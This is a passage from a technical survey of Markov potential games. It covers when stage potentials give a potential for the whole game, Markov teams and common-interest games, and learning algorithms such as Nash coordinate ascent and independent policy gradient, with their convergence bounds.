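∂V_2/∂q = (3p − 2)(4 − 2γp) / (1 − γpq)².

The factors 2 − γq and 4 − 2γp are always positive, so player 1 gains by choosing 0 more often if q is above 1/6 and loses if q is below it. Player 2 gains by choosing 0 more often if p is above 2/3 and loses if p is below it. The same thresholds apply in the stage game, where the derivatives of φ(p, q) are 2(6q − 1) and 4(3p − 2). The stage potential φ is therefore an ordinal potential for the whole game. This potential is highest when both players always choose 0, which is an equilibrium.

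The game has no weighted potential, though this cannot be seen from the deterministic policies alone. With γ = 1/2, player 1's gains around the path above sum to −17 and player 2's to 14, and these cancel if the weights are in the ratio 17 to 14. Replacing player 1's policy of always choosing 0 with a fair coin toss at every visit changes the sums to −6 and 17/3, which cancel only if the ratio is 18 to 17, so no fixed weights work for both paths.

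Neither the XOR game nor the two-round dilemma has even an ordinal potential. In the XOR game, every move around the path in the opposite direction raises the moving player's value. In the two-round dilemma, three of the four moves raise the moving player's value and the fourth leaves it unchanged. An ordinal potential would have to rise along these paths and yet return to its starting value. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) weakens the definition in another way, by allowing a small error α, and an exact Markov potential game is the case α = 0.

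### A potential despite a zero-sum state

Leonardos and colleagues also construct a Markov potential game in which one stage game has no potential. In state s₀, two players play matching pennies for a stake of 1. The game then moves to a state that depends on their actions, where they have no choice to make. There each player receives what the other received in s₀, divided by γ to offset one step of discounting. Each player's discounted rewards from the two states therefore sum to zero.

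Next comes a state s*, whose stage game has an exact potential with entries 4, 3, 3 and 0. After each step in s*, play returns to s₀ with a fixed probability p₀ and otherwise stays in s*. If r̄_i is player i's expected reward at one visit to s*, the values are

V_i(π, s*) = r̄_i / (1 − γ(1 − p₀) − γ³p₀),

V_i(π, s₀) = γ² V_i(π, s*).

The denominator is the same for both players and does not depend on their policies. Replacing r̄_i with the expected stage potential of s* gives a potential from each of these states. This potential does not include the actions in s₀, since they affect neither player's total. If p₀ depended on the actions in s*, the denominator would depend on the policies, as it does in the Battle of the Sexes. Leonardos and colleagues do not settle whether an exact potential would exist in that case.

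The construction also works in an episodic game, without the division by γ. A variant reverses the players' roles between two states that they cannot tell apart. Any policy then prescribes the same behaviour in both states, so a player's expected gain in one state equals their expected loss in the other.

This game also meets the stricter definition in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, because its potential function can be written as a discounted sum of a function φ(s, a). φ can be 0 in s₀ and in the states that follow it, and equal to the stage potential in s*. This φ is not a stage potential in s₀, because it leaves out the immediate gains and losses, but it is correct for the whole game because those gains and losses do not last.

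#### What each state must satisfy

The stage game leaves out future rewards, so the right game to examine in each state has payoffs Q_{h,i}(s, a), the immediate reward plus the expected future value. In an episodic game, if all policies are fixed except the players' choices in state s at step h, these choices affect each player's value through Q_{h,i}(s, a) multiplied by the probability of reaching s at that step. If this probability is positive and the whole game has a potential, the one-shot game with these payoffs must also have an exact potential, whatever policies the players use at later steps.

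In the first step of the two-step XOR game, the payoffs Q_{1,i} form matching pennies, although the stage game is trivial. In the state s₀ above, the stage game is matching pennies, but adding the later compensation makes the payoffs constant. At the last step, Q_{H,i} is just the reward, so every reachable stage game at that step of an episodic Markov potential game must have an exact potential. A zero-sum state like s₀ can therefore occur only where a later step can compensate for it.

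### Conditions that suffice

Leonardos and colleagues give two conditions under which stage potentials do produce a potential for the whole game. In both cases that potential is the expected discounted sum of φ.

The first, C1, is that the players' actions do not affect the transitions, so that P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s). The probability of being in state s at time t is then the same for all policies, and

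D_i(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_s Pr(s_t = s) · E[ d_i(s, a_−i) ],

where the last expectation depends only on the other players' policies in s. Nothing in this formula involves player i's policy, so D_i is a dummy term of the whole game. Suppose, for example, that the three drivers from the bridge-and-tunnel example cross the river every day and that rain slows the bridge. The drivers can respond to the weather but cannot change it, so their daily choices form a Markov potential game.

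*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves the same result and calls such a game "merely a collection of potential games". In such a game, a player has no reason to accept a lower reward now for a better state later, so choosing the best immediate action in each state is a best response. Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Markov Population Potential Game*, consider the condition too restrictive for most applications.

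The second condition, C2, includes C1 as a special case. It allows actions to affect the transitions but requires that no player can influence their own D_i. Formally, Leonardos and colleagues require that, for every state s and every start state, the derivatives of D_i with respect to player i's action probabilities in s all equal the same number c_s. Since the probabilities in a state sum to 1, a player who raises one of them by δ must lower the others by δ in total. The effects on D_i are then c_s δ and −c_s δ, which cancel. D_i is therefore constant along the line between any two policies of player i.

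Leonardos and colleagues call this condition "equality of individual dummy terms", which could be misleading. In the multi-stage prisoner's dilemma, the dummy terms are the same function of the other player's action in both states, yet the game has no potential. The condition on the derivatives excludes this game. C2 holds if each player's dummy term is constant, since D_i, which adds up these terms, is then constant too. If all the constants are zero, the players share one reward.

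Whether C2 holds can also depend on the choice of stage potential. Adding a constant k(s) to φ in a state s gives another valid stage potential and lowers every player's dummy term there by k(s). In the two-step dilemma with a bonus, setting φ = 0 in the good state leaves each player with a dummy term of 2.5, which they can gain or lose by their actions. Setting φ = 2.5 there removes the dummy term. No such adjustment helps in the XOR game, because moving from state 0 to state 1 lowers player 1's dummy term by 2 and raises player 2's by 2, while k(s) changes both by the same amount in the same direction.

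#### Separate states and large populations

A further condition restricts the policies as well as the game, as in the shared radio channel, where users respond only to their own batteries. *Gradient play in stochastic games* states this condition for finitely many states and actions. Each player has a local state that only their own actions change, and each player chooses actions based only on their own local state. If player i's reward is φ(s, a) plus a term that depends only on the other players' local states and actions, the game has a potential for these local policies. The paper gives traffic congestion as another application.

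According to Liu and colleagues, Brock and co-authors relaxed this condition in 2025 by allowing shared state components. They still require that a player's local state and action not affect the transition probabilities of the other players' states.

Liu and colleagues extend the idea to populations so large that no single traveller has a noticeable effect on the rest. The variables are flows, each being the share of the population in a given state taking a given action. Transition probabilities may depend on a traveller's own action and may also depend on the flows, as when congestion makes a taxi less likely to find a passenger. Their version of a stage potential requires that a rise in one flow change the reward for a second as much as an equal rise in the second changes the reward for the first.

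Liu and colleagues add a condition on the transitions. A slight rise in one flow may make some travellers more likely to reach a given state and others less likely, but these changes must cancel when summed over the population. The discounted sum of the stage potentials is then a potential for the population game. This condition is weaker than the usual assumption in traffic models of this kind, which is that transition probabilities do not depend on the flows. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that transport applications often meet the reward condition but generally not the transition condition. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) makes a similar point about games with finitely many players, describing the potential assumption as rigid once the players' interests differ.

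#### The first step of an episode

An episodic game allows more conflict between the players, because dummy terms at the first step do not prevent it from being a Markov potential game. The start state s₁ is fixed and the players act at the same time, so player i cannot influence the state or the other players' actions at that step. Player i's policy therefore does not affect the expected first dummy term, which is the average of d_i(s₁, a_−i) over the others' choices.

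Any one-shot game with an exact potential can thus serve as the first step, however much the players' interests conflict in it. If all players receive the same rewards at every later step, the whole game has the potential

Φ(π) = E_π[ φ(s₁, a₁) + r_2(s₂, a₂) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) ],

where a₁ is the first joint action and r_h is the shared reward at step h. The transitions may depend on the actions in any way. The two-step dilemma with a bonus has this form. The two-round dilemma does not, because its second round again contains dummy terms, and the players can now influence them.

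The same reasoning applies when the actions in the first k steps do not affect the transitions. No policy can then change the state probabilities in steps 1 through k + 1, so the dummy terms in those steps are harmless. In the discounted form, play may return to the start state, where the dummy term counts again. The first visit is still harmless, so the sums for the multi-stage dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, 3γ/(1 − γ) and −3γ/(1 − γ), are both zero when γ is zero.

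## Markov teams as a special case

A Markov team, also called a cooperative game or identical-interest game, is a Markov game in which all players receive the same reward for every joint action in every state. It therefore has no dummy terms. In other games, stage potentials can fail to combine into a potential for the whole game because players influence their own dummy terms. In the discounted form, the players must also have the same discount factor, a condition included in the definition that Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) give in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*. Without this condition, players with identical rewards could still prefer different outcomes. Suppose both players can receive either 1 now or 2 one step later. A player with a discount factor of 0.4 values the later reward at 0.8 and prefers 1 now, while a player with a factor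 of 0.6 values it at 1.2 and prefers to wait.

### From team theory to Markov teams

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory between the 1950s and the early 1970s. They studied organisations whose members share a goal but have different information, so the main problem is deciding who should know what and how each member should act on it. In a Markov team, every player sees the current state, so the remaining problem is coordinating actions that the players choose separately.

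Craig Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) extended the Markov decision process to several decision makers who share one utility function, and discussed how they could coordinate in each state, by convention or by learning. Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, treated the whole team as one large decision process whose actions are joint actions. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that the process can be described compactly in terms of separate variables, and approximated its value by a sum of simpler functions.

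Other researchers studied whether a team can learn to coordinate. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished learners who ignore the other players from learners who estimate the value of joint actions. Wang and Sandholm (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, gave the first algorithm that reaches an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any Markov team. In their setting, players observe one another's actions. Yongacoglu and his co-authors later obtained a somewhat weaker guarantee for players who see only the state, their own actions and their own costs.

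### Shared rewards and similar preferences

Two players can rank all outcomes, and all lotteries over them, in the same way and still not form a team. Suppose that player 1 receives 1 and player 2 receives 2 if they choose the same one of two actions, and both receive 0 otherwise. Starting from a match, player 1 switches and loses 1, player 2 switches and gains 2, player 1 switches back and loses 1, and player 2 switches back and gains 2. These changes sum to 2 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential, although it has a weighted one. The closed-path test adds up the gains of different players, so its result depends on the units in which each player's reward is measured, which are the same for everyone in a team.

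In a Markov game, agreement about outcomes may not even come from a common scale. The Battle of the Sexes that Leonardos and colleagues constructed is an example. With γ = 3/4, its deterministic profiles have these values:

| Player 1's and player 2's actions | V_1 | V_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1, 0 | −5 | −4 |

Both players rank the four profiles in the same order, yet the game has no exact potential.

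Guo and Zhang define a team slightly more broadly, by equal values instead of equal rewards, so the players may receive their rewards at different times. For example, if player 1 receives a payment at the first step of an episode and player 2 receives the same payment at the second, their rewards differ at each of those steps but have the same total.

### Why every team has a potential

With one reward function, the Bellman equations are the same for every player. At the last step, each player's value in a state is the average of the same rewards. At each earlier step, it is the average of the same rewards plus the same future values. Working back to the start gives

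V_1(π) = V_2(π) = … = V_m(π) = V(π)

for every policy profile π. Now set Φ = V. Under any unilateral deviation, the deviating player's value and Φ change by the same amount because they are the same function. The dummy terms of the whole game, U_i = V_i − Φ, are all zero. In the discounted form, the same argument applies from every start state.

The proof holds for any transitions. In the XOR game, the players wanted to be in different states, and the game had no potential. If both instead received 2 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, their actions would determine the next state as before, but a player who caused a move to state 1 would lose as much as the other. The proof also holds for any policies, including fixed plans, rules that respond to the state and neural networks, because any change of policy alters all the players' values equally. Guo and Zhang accordingly state the result for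 continuous time as well.

Some Markov potential games are not Markov teams, as Alatur and colleagues (2023) note. The two-step dilemma with a bonus has a potential, but when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, their values are 5 and 0. Changing the units or adding constants would not turn this game into a team, because player 1 prefers that outcome to mutual defection, while player 2 prefers mutual defection.

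A Markov potential game gives all players the same value at every profile only if its dummy terms U_i are constant. Equal values require U_1 = U_2 = … = U_m. Since each U_i cannot depend on player i's policy, a function equal to all of them cannot depend on any player's policy.

In some families of games, every Markov potential game is a Markov team. Guo and Zhang show that a linear-quadratic game has a potential only if the players' costs are identical, assuming that each player's controls can push the state in every direction. Each player can then steer the whole state, whatever the others do. The other players' rules respond to the state, so each player can also influence their actions, and a cost that depends on either the state or those actions is not a dummy term. Guo and Zhang remark that few Markov potential games other than teams are known, and they add a class in which each player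 controls a separate state and responds only to it.

### A team with the same incentives

Most Markov potential games are not teams, but each has the same unilateral incentives as a game in which every player receives Φ. Since V_i = Φ + U_i and player i cannot affect U_i, a deviation by player i changes their payoff by the same amount in both games. The two games therefore have the same best responses and Nash equilibria. They also have the same approximate equilibria, because at every profile, each player's largest possible gain from deviating is the same in both games.

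The team equivalent to the two-step dilemma has the same states and transitions. Both players receive the rewards in the second column at the first step and the bonus in the third column at the second step.

| First-step actions | Team's first reward | Team's bonus | Team's value | Original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| C, D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0, 5 |
| D, C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5, 0 |
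| D, D | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria of both games. The team's best outcome is mutual defection, but each player in the original game does best under mutual cooperation.

If the players could sign a binding agreement, those in the original game would agree to cooperate, while those in the equivalent team game would agree to defect. The team game therefore reliably predicts what a single player would do, but not what a group would do or how well any player would fare.

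The original players' loss at the maximum of Φ can be arbitrarily large. Suppose each player also receives K whenever the other cooperates at the first step. This reward enters only the dummy terms, so Φ does not change and mutual defection still maximises it. Mutual cooperation is now worth 5.5 + K to each player, and mutual defection is still worth 1.

### When the equivalent team is a Markov team

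A game that gives every player the payoff Φ(π) is a one-shot game in which each action is a whole policy. It is a Markov team on the original states only if Φ(π) can be written as the expected sum of rewards φ(s, a) received at each step. As shown earlier, this is always possible in an episodic game, up to an additive constant, if φ may vary with the step.

For discounted games, Alatur and colleagues (2024) require this form from the outset, unlike Leonardos and colleagues, but they do not say whether the more general definition admits any additional games. It does not when the game has finitely many states and actions and the players use stationary policies. To see this, take a potential Φ_s from every start state and define

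φ̄(s, π) = Φ_s(π) − γ Σ_{s′} P^π(s′ | s) Φ_{s′}(π),

where P^π(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under π. This is what remains of the potential for the current step after subtracting the discounted potential of the next state. Write U_{i,s} for player i's dummy term from s, so that Φ_s = V_i − U_{i,s}, and r̄_i(s, π) for player i's expected immediate reward in s. The Bellman equation for V_i then gives

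φ̄(s, π) = r̄_i(s, π) − U_{i,s}(π_−i) + γ Σ_{s′} P^π(s′ | s) U_{i,s′}(π_−i).

When the other players' policies are fixed, the dummy terms on the right do not change with player i's policy. The expected reward and the transition probabilities depend only on player i's action probabilities in s and are affine in those probabilities. The left side is the same function for every player, so the same holds for each player in turn. Hence φ̄(s, π) depends only on the players' action probabilities in s, and it is the average of some function φ(s, a) over their joint actions there.

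Rearranged, the definition of φ̄ reads

Φ_s(π) = φ̄(s, π) + γ Σ_{s′} P^π(s′ | s) Φ_{s′}(π).

This is the Bellman equation for a team with reward φ, so Φ_s(π) is that team's value from s. The two definitions therefore cover the same games when both require a potential from every start state. A single deterministic profile also maximises Φ_s from every start state, because a Markov decision process with reward φ has a policy that is optimal from every state.

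The argument uses the potential for every possible next state. Those potentials may not exist if a discounted game has a potential only from one start state, or only on average over random start states. None of the papers mentioned here settles whether the potential is then still a discounted sum of rewards.

### Finding the best outcome of a team

Dynamic programming over joint actions finds a team's best profile. Set V*_{H+1}(s) = 0 and work backwards through

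V*_h(s) = max_a [ r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) V*_{h+1}(s′) ].

If the players choose a joint action that attains the maximum in each state, no other profile gives any player a higher value. The same calculation with φ in place of r_h finds a profile that maximizes the potential in any episodic Markov potential game, but as the dilemma shows, that profile may be bad for every player.

The players of a team can do as well as a single decision maker because the best joint policy is deterministic. Under constraints, they may do worse. In the earlier example from Alatur and colleagues (2023), the two players may choose action 2 together at most half the time. A single decision maker could toss one coin to decide whether both players choose action 1 or both choose action 2, for an expected reward of 3.5. Players who randomise independently can reach only about 3.09, because they sometimes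 choose different actions.

Because of this gap, a standard method for constrained decision problems also fails. The method replaces the constraint with a penalty for violating it. For a single decision maker, a suitable penalty gives the correct optimal value. In the example, Alatur and colleagues find that the best penalty gives 3.5, a value the independent players cannot reach. With that penalty, always choosing action 2 appears optimal for both players, although it violates the constraint.

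### Miscoordination

Even in an unconstrained team, players who know the best value may fail to obtain it. If two players each have two actions, and both receive 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, there are two best profiles. When the players aim for different ones, both receive 0. Boutilier points out in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* that such problems also make it hard to judge the value of earlier choices, because the value of reaching a state depends on whether the players will coordinate there.

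Suppose a team can either play this matching game forever or receive a safe 0.7 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under dynamic programming, which assumes perfect coordination, the matching game is worth 10 and the safe option 7. If both players toss a fair coin at every step, the matching game is worth only 5. But if they toss coins until they first match and then repeat those actions, it is worth about 9.1. The team should therefore choose the matching game if it has this convention and the safe option if it can only toss coins. Boutilier's method accounts for this difference by adding the condition of the coordination mechanism to the state. In this example, that would be whether the players have already matched, and on which action.

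A team can also settle in an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a one-state example in which the two players are in equilibrium if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, but each player's cost per step is 2a higher when both choose action 1. The discounted difference is 2a/(1 − γ), which has no upper bound because a can be any positive number. Neither player can fix this alone, because switching alone raises that player's cost further.

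Their simulations use a team with a low-cost state 1 and a high-cost state 2. If both players choose the action with the same number as the current state, the next state is the low-cost one with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it is the high-cost one with probability 0.95. In the high-cost state, the players can incur a cost of 10 and probably stay, or a cost of 13 and probably leave. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best policy is for both players always to match the state. Three worse deterministic equilibria also exist, in which both players always choose action 1, always choose action 2, or always choose the action that does not match the state. In each, the players can reach the low-cost state more often only if both change their policies at the same time.

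#### Learning to leave a bad equilibrium

A player who cannot see the others' actions can't easily tell whether a poor result came from a bad policy, bad luck or a teammate's experiment. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe an earlier method in which players update their estimates only when they see an improvement and blame any other result on their teammates. This method finds the best policy when rewards and transitions are deterministic, but it performs poorly when they are random, because a lucky result can look like an improvement.

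Their own algorithm keeps each player's main policy fixed for a long period, apart from occasional random actions, so each player faces a nearly unchanging environment and can estimate how well its policy performs. The player then compares this estimate with the best one from a limited number of recent periods. If the current estimate is about as good, the player rarely tries a new policy at random, and if it is worse, the player experiments more often. The team therefore spends little time at bad equilibria and much more at the best profile. Old estimates eventually drop out of the comparison, so an unusually lucky one does not remain the standard forever.

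With suitable settings, the long-run probability that the players use an optimal profile can be made as close to 1 as desired. In the two-state simulations, they used one more than 90% of the time when satisfied players experimented with probability 0.001.

If a game is not a team, finding the optimum of its equivalent team could harm the players. In the two-step dilemma, an algorithm that found this optimum would lead the players from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, which is worse for both.

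### Common-interest games

The guarantee by Yongacoglu and colleagues also covers common-interest games, in which players may have different rewards but agree on what is best. In these games, some deterministic profile is best for every player from every start state, and every other deterministic profile either shares this property or gives every player a lower total value, summed over the start states. All teams meet these conditions.

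The two-step dilemma with a bonus is a common-interest game in the same sense, because mutual cooperation gives each player 5.5 and no other first-step choices give either player more than 5. The game is also a Markov potential game, but it is not a team. An outcome that both players consider best need not maximize Φ.

Neither of the two classes contains the other. Without the bonus, the dilemma still has a potential, but each player's favourite outcome is to defect while the other cooperates, so there is no common interest. Conversely, suppose two players choose among three actions. If both choose action 3, each receives 3, and if only one does, each receives −2. If neither does, they use actions 1 and 2 to play matching pennies for a stake of 1. Both players' favourite outcome is that both choose action 3, but the game has no potential because it contains matching pennies.

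### Weakly acyclic games

The last example also shows that a common interest does not always lead players to an equilibrium. If the players start with actions 1 and 2 and one of them switches to a best response, that player moves to the other of these two actions, because choosing action 3 alone would lower the payoff by 2. They can keep switching forever without reaching the outcome they both prefer. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a game with the same pattern.

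A Markov game is weakly acyclic if it has no trap of this kind, meaning that from every deterministic profile, some sequence of strict best responses leads to a deterministic equilibrium. A best response is strict if it makes the player who adopts it better off. The definition by Yongacoglu and colleagues lets several players switch at once.

Every Markov potential game is weakly acyclic because each switch to a strict best response raises Φ, or the sum of the potentials if each start state has its own. One-shot potential games have the finite improvement property for the same reason. In a team, each switch also raises every player's value, whereas in other Markov potential games it may lower the values of the players who do not switch.

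A weakly acyclic game need not have an exact potential. The Battle of the Sexes has none, but it is weakly acyclic because it has an ordinal potential, which rises with every strict best response. The XOR game is not weakly acyclic because it has no deterministic equilibrium.

| Class | Exact potential | Deterministic equilibrium | An outcome that is best for every player | Best responses can always reach an equilibrium |
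|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov teams | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Markov potential games | yes | yes | not always | yes |
| Common-interest games | not always | yes | yes | not always |
| Weakly acyclic games | not always | yes | not always | yes |

Weak acyclicity requires only that some sequence leads to an equilibrium, so players may still fail to reach one. In the matching game, two players who start with different actions and both switch at every step will never match. Yongacoglu and colleagues avoid this by having each player who wants to switch stay put with some probability, so that eventually only one of them switches and they match.

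*Markov α-Potential Games* describes determining whether a given game is weakly acyclic as an open problem. If the rewards and transitions are known, one could in principle list all the deterministic stationary profiles and follow the best responses from each. But a game with ten states and two players, each with two actions, already has 2²⁰ such profiles, more than a million, and each additional player multiplies the number by 1,024.

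## Finding equilibria by raising the potential, 2021 to 2026

Players in a Markov potential game can find an equilibrium by each improving their own value, without listing the deterministic profiles or knowing Φ. Whenever one player gains by changing policy alone, Φ rises by the same amount. Because Φ has a maximum, only finitely many gains of any given size are possible. In the algorithms published since 2021, players either take turns making large policy changes or all make small changes at once.

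### Taking turns

Song and colleagues proposed Nash-CA, short for Nash coordinate ascent, for episodic games whose rewards and transitions the players do not know. The players start with any deterministic policies and repeat the following round:

1. They play the current profile for about H²/ε² episodes, and each player estimates V_i(π) by averaging their total rewards.
2. Each player in turn learns an approximate best response while the others keep their policies.
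3. The players try out each new policy against the others' old ones for another H²/ε² episodes or so. The estimated gain Δ_i is the new average minus the old one.
4. If the largest Δ_i exceeds ε/2, that player adopts the new policy and everybody else keeps the old one. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

In the second step, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Song and colleagues use a method that keeps upper and lower estimates of each action's value and always takes the action with the highest upper estimate. That estimate can be high because the action is good or because the player has seldom tried it, in which case trying it lowers the estimate. The method needs about H³SA_i/ε² episodes and produces a deterministic policy, so the final profile is deterministic too.

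With high probability, each learned policy is within ε/4 of a best response and each average is within ε/8 of the true value. An estimated gain is the difference of two averages, so it is wrong by at most ε/4. When a player adopts a new policy, the true gain is therefore at least ε/2 − ε/4 = ε/4, and Φ rises by at least that much. Since Φ lies between 0 and Φ_max, players can adopt new policies at most 4Φ_max/ε times. When the algorithm stops, no learned policy gains more than ε/2 + ε/4, and a best response could add at most another ε/4, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

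Multiplying the number of rounds by the episodes in each gives a total of order

Φ_max H³ S (A_1 + … + A_m) / ε³,

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters only when ε is large. The bound contains the sum of the players' action numbers and not their product. The best earlier algorithm for general Markov games needs a number of episodes proportional to the product, but only to 1/ε². For thirty players with two actions each, and leaving the other factors aside, it would need fewer episodes only if ε were below about 0.00000006.

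Adopting the largest gain can leave both players worse off than adopting a smaller one. In the two-step dilemma with a bonus, suppose that player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects and both know their values exactly. Player 1 would gain 1 by defecting, and player 2 would gain 0.5 by cooperating. Under Nash-CA, player 1 switches, and the players end at mutual defection with 1 each. If player 2 had switched instead, they would have ended at mutual cooperation with 5.5 each.

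Song and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that returns a deterministic ε-Nash equilibrium needs at least order H²(A_1 + … + A_m)/ε² episodes in the worst case. Their hard examples are teams in which all players have the same even number of actions. In the simplest version, each joint action gives every player a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for a few good ones, which do so with probability 1/2 + ε. Song and colleagues use error-correcting codes to place the good joint actions so that, from any other joint action, one player can reach a good one by changing their own action. With seven players and two actions each, 16 good joint actions out of 128 are enough. Only the good joint actions can then be deterministic equilibria, since at any other joint action some player could gain ε by switching.

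Distinguishing a probability of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + ε takes about 1/ε² trials, and only trials of good joint actions help find them. When each player has two actions, at most a fraction 2/m of the joint actions are good, so the search takes on the order of m/ε² trials. Nash-CA's guarantee is larger than this lower bound by a factor of 1/ε. The lower bound also doesn't include the number of states, because the players who could gain may differ from state to state, while an ε-Nash equilibrium limits only what each player can gain alone.

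### Moving together

Nash-CA requires the players to take turns and compare their gains. In independent policy gradient, which Leonardos and colleagues and *Gradient play in stochastic games* analysed for discounted games, all players update at the same time. Each player treats the action probabilities as adjustable numbers and moves them a little in the direction that raises their own value fastest:

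π_i ← Proj( π_i + η ∂V_i/∂π_i ).

Here η is the step size, and Proj replaces the result in each state with the nearest valid probability distribution. Since V_i and Φ have the same derivatives with respect to player i's probabilities, the players' separate steps together form one gradient ascent step on Φ. Projecting each player's policy separately also gives the nearest valid profile, because the squared distance between two profiles is the sum of the squared distances between the players' policies.

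Simultaneous moves can fail to raise the potential, as when all three drivers left the bridge for the tunnel. Small steps prevent this. Leonardos and colleagues show that the slope of Φ changes by at most 2mγA_max/(1 − γ)³ per unit of distance. If the step size η is the inverse of this bound, each joint step raises Φ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance that the players move. Because Φ is bounded, the sum of these squared distances is also bounded, so the shortest of T steps has length at most of order 1/√T. When a step is short, Φ is almost flat in every direction the players could move.

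#### From a flat spot to an equilibrium

A function can be flat far from its maximum, so one more argument is necessary. Write d(s) for the discounted share of time that play spends in state s, and Q̄_i(s, a_i) for player i's expected total reward from taking a_i in s, averaged over the others' actions, when everyone follows the current profile afterwards. Then

∂V_i/∂π_i(a_i | s) = d(s) Q̄_i(s, a_i) / (1 − γ).

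If player i has a better policy against the same opponents, that policy must visit some state in which it prefers actions with a higher Q̄_i than the current mixture. Shifting probability to those actions raises V_i, as long as current play reaches the state. The slope of V_i is proportional to how often current play visits the state, but the possible gain depends on how often the better policy would visit it. The slope can therefore be small while the possible gain is large only if these two frequencies are very different.

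Both papers bound the difference with a mismatch coefficient. Leonardos and colleagues define theirs, written κ here, as the largest ratio, over all policies and states, of the share of time spent in a state to the probability of starting there. If play starts in a state 1% of the time and some policy spends half its time there, κ is at least 50. A profile at which Φ can rise by at most δ per unit of distance is a κ√S δ/(1 − γ)-Nash equilibrium.

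With exact derivatives, the players need order 1/ε² updates to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. The bound by Leonardos and colleagues is

16 m γ κ² S A_max Φ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²).

It guarantees that at least one profile along the way is an ε-Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the last. *Gradient play in stochastic games* obtains a similar bound on the average squared gap and shows that the gap tends to zero. It assumes that every state has a positive chance of occurring under every profile.

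For weighted potentials, Leonardos and colleagues obtain the same rates up to constant factors. For ordinal potentials, they argue only that if Φ is differentiable, the players eventually approach an equilibrium. They give no rate because nothing limits how quickly the slope of an ordinal potential can change.

#### Learning from play

Players who do not know the game must estimate their derivatives. Leonardos and colleagues let each episode continue with probability γ after every step. For each action taken, a player computes the derivative of the logarithm of its probability. The player then multiplies the sum of these derivatives by the total reward, which gives the right derivative on average. The estimate becomes very noisy when an action is rare, because the logarithm is steep near zero, so each player chooses uniformly at random a small fraction of the time. With this exploration and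 a step size proportional to ε⁴, the players need order 1/ε⁶ updates to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in expectation.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* argues that unbiased estimates are hard to obtain in general, and reaches the same order with a different method. The players keep their policies fixed for a long block of play, while each records the states, their own actions and their own rewards. Each player uses these records to estimate the averaged Markov decision process that the others' policies create, calculates the derivatives from this estimate, and takes one gradient step. A block lasts order m/ε⁴ steps of play, and the players need order 1/ε² blocks, for a total of order m/ε⁶. The proof assumes that, after some fixed number of steps of play, every state has at least some minimum probability, whatever the players do.

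These guarantees cover the worst case, and the settings they imply are far too conservative to use in practice. In the second method, ε = 0.1 implies more than two billion steps per block, even before the numbers of players, states and actions enter the bound.

### Eight players and four facilities

Leonardos and colleagues tested independent policy gradient in a game with eight players, who each choose one of four facilities, A to D, at every step. A player's reward is the facility's weight times the number of players there, so each player earns more at a fuller facility. The weights rise from A to D. The game has a safe state and a distancing state. If more than four players choose the same facility in the safe state, the game moves to the distancing state, where every reward is lower by a large constant. It returns to the safe state only when no facility has more than two players.

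The discount factor was 0.99. The players estimated their derivatives from batches of 20 episodes, each 20 steps long. In one set of ten runs, all players used a step size of 0.0001, and in another, each player drew its own step size between 0.00005 and 0.0005. The theorem would have required a step size of roughly 10⁻⁸, thousands of times smaller.

All runs reached the same deterministic equilibrium. In the safe state, four players go to each of the two best facilities, C and D, which is the most crowding the rule allows. In the distancing state, two players go to each facility, and the game returns to the safe state. The players converged faster with unequal step sizes because some took larger steps. With a step size of 0.001, they did not converge consistently.

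Every state of this game is a congestion game and so has a stage potential, but the whole game fails the closed-path test. Suppose that, in the safe state, players 3 to 6 choose D, while players 2, 7 and 8 choose C. Player 1 then decides whether D becomes too crowded, which triggers the distancing state. In the distancing state, suppose that player 1 chooses A and players 3 to 8 divide equally between C and D, which keeps play in that state. Player 1 can switch between C and D in the safe state, and player 2 can switch between A and B in the distancing state. If each switches and then switches back, with player 1 moving first, the gains sum to γ(w_B − w_A)/(1 − γ), where w_A and w_B are the weights of A and B. When player 1 triggers the distancing state, this also changes what player 2 does, which changes player 1's own dummy term.

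The experiment therefore shows that independent policy gradient can succeed in a game without an exact potential and with steps far larger than the theorem permits, but it doesn't test the theorem.

### Better rates and more players

The derivative of a player's value contains the factor d(s), so players learn slowly in states they seldom visit. If one state takes up 1% of play and another 50%, the same difference in Q̄_i produces a step fifty times smaller in the first. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed this factor from the update, so each player adds η Q̄_i(s, a_i) to the probability of each action before projecting.

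The new direction is not the slope of Φ, so the earlier proof does not apply. Ding and colleagues instead break a simultaneous update into changes by one player at a time, and bound the error this introduces because the players actually move together. This gives a bound of order 1/ε² that can be stated without the number of states, though κ may grow with that number. If actions do not affect transitions and the game starts from its long-run distribution of states, κ is 1 for any number of states.

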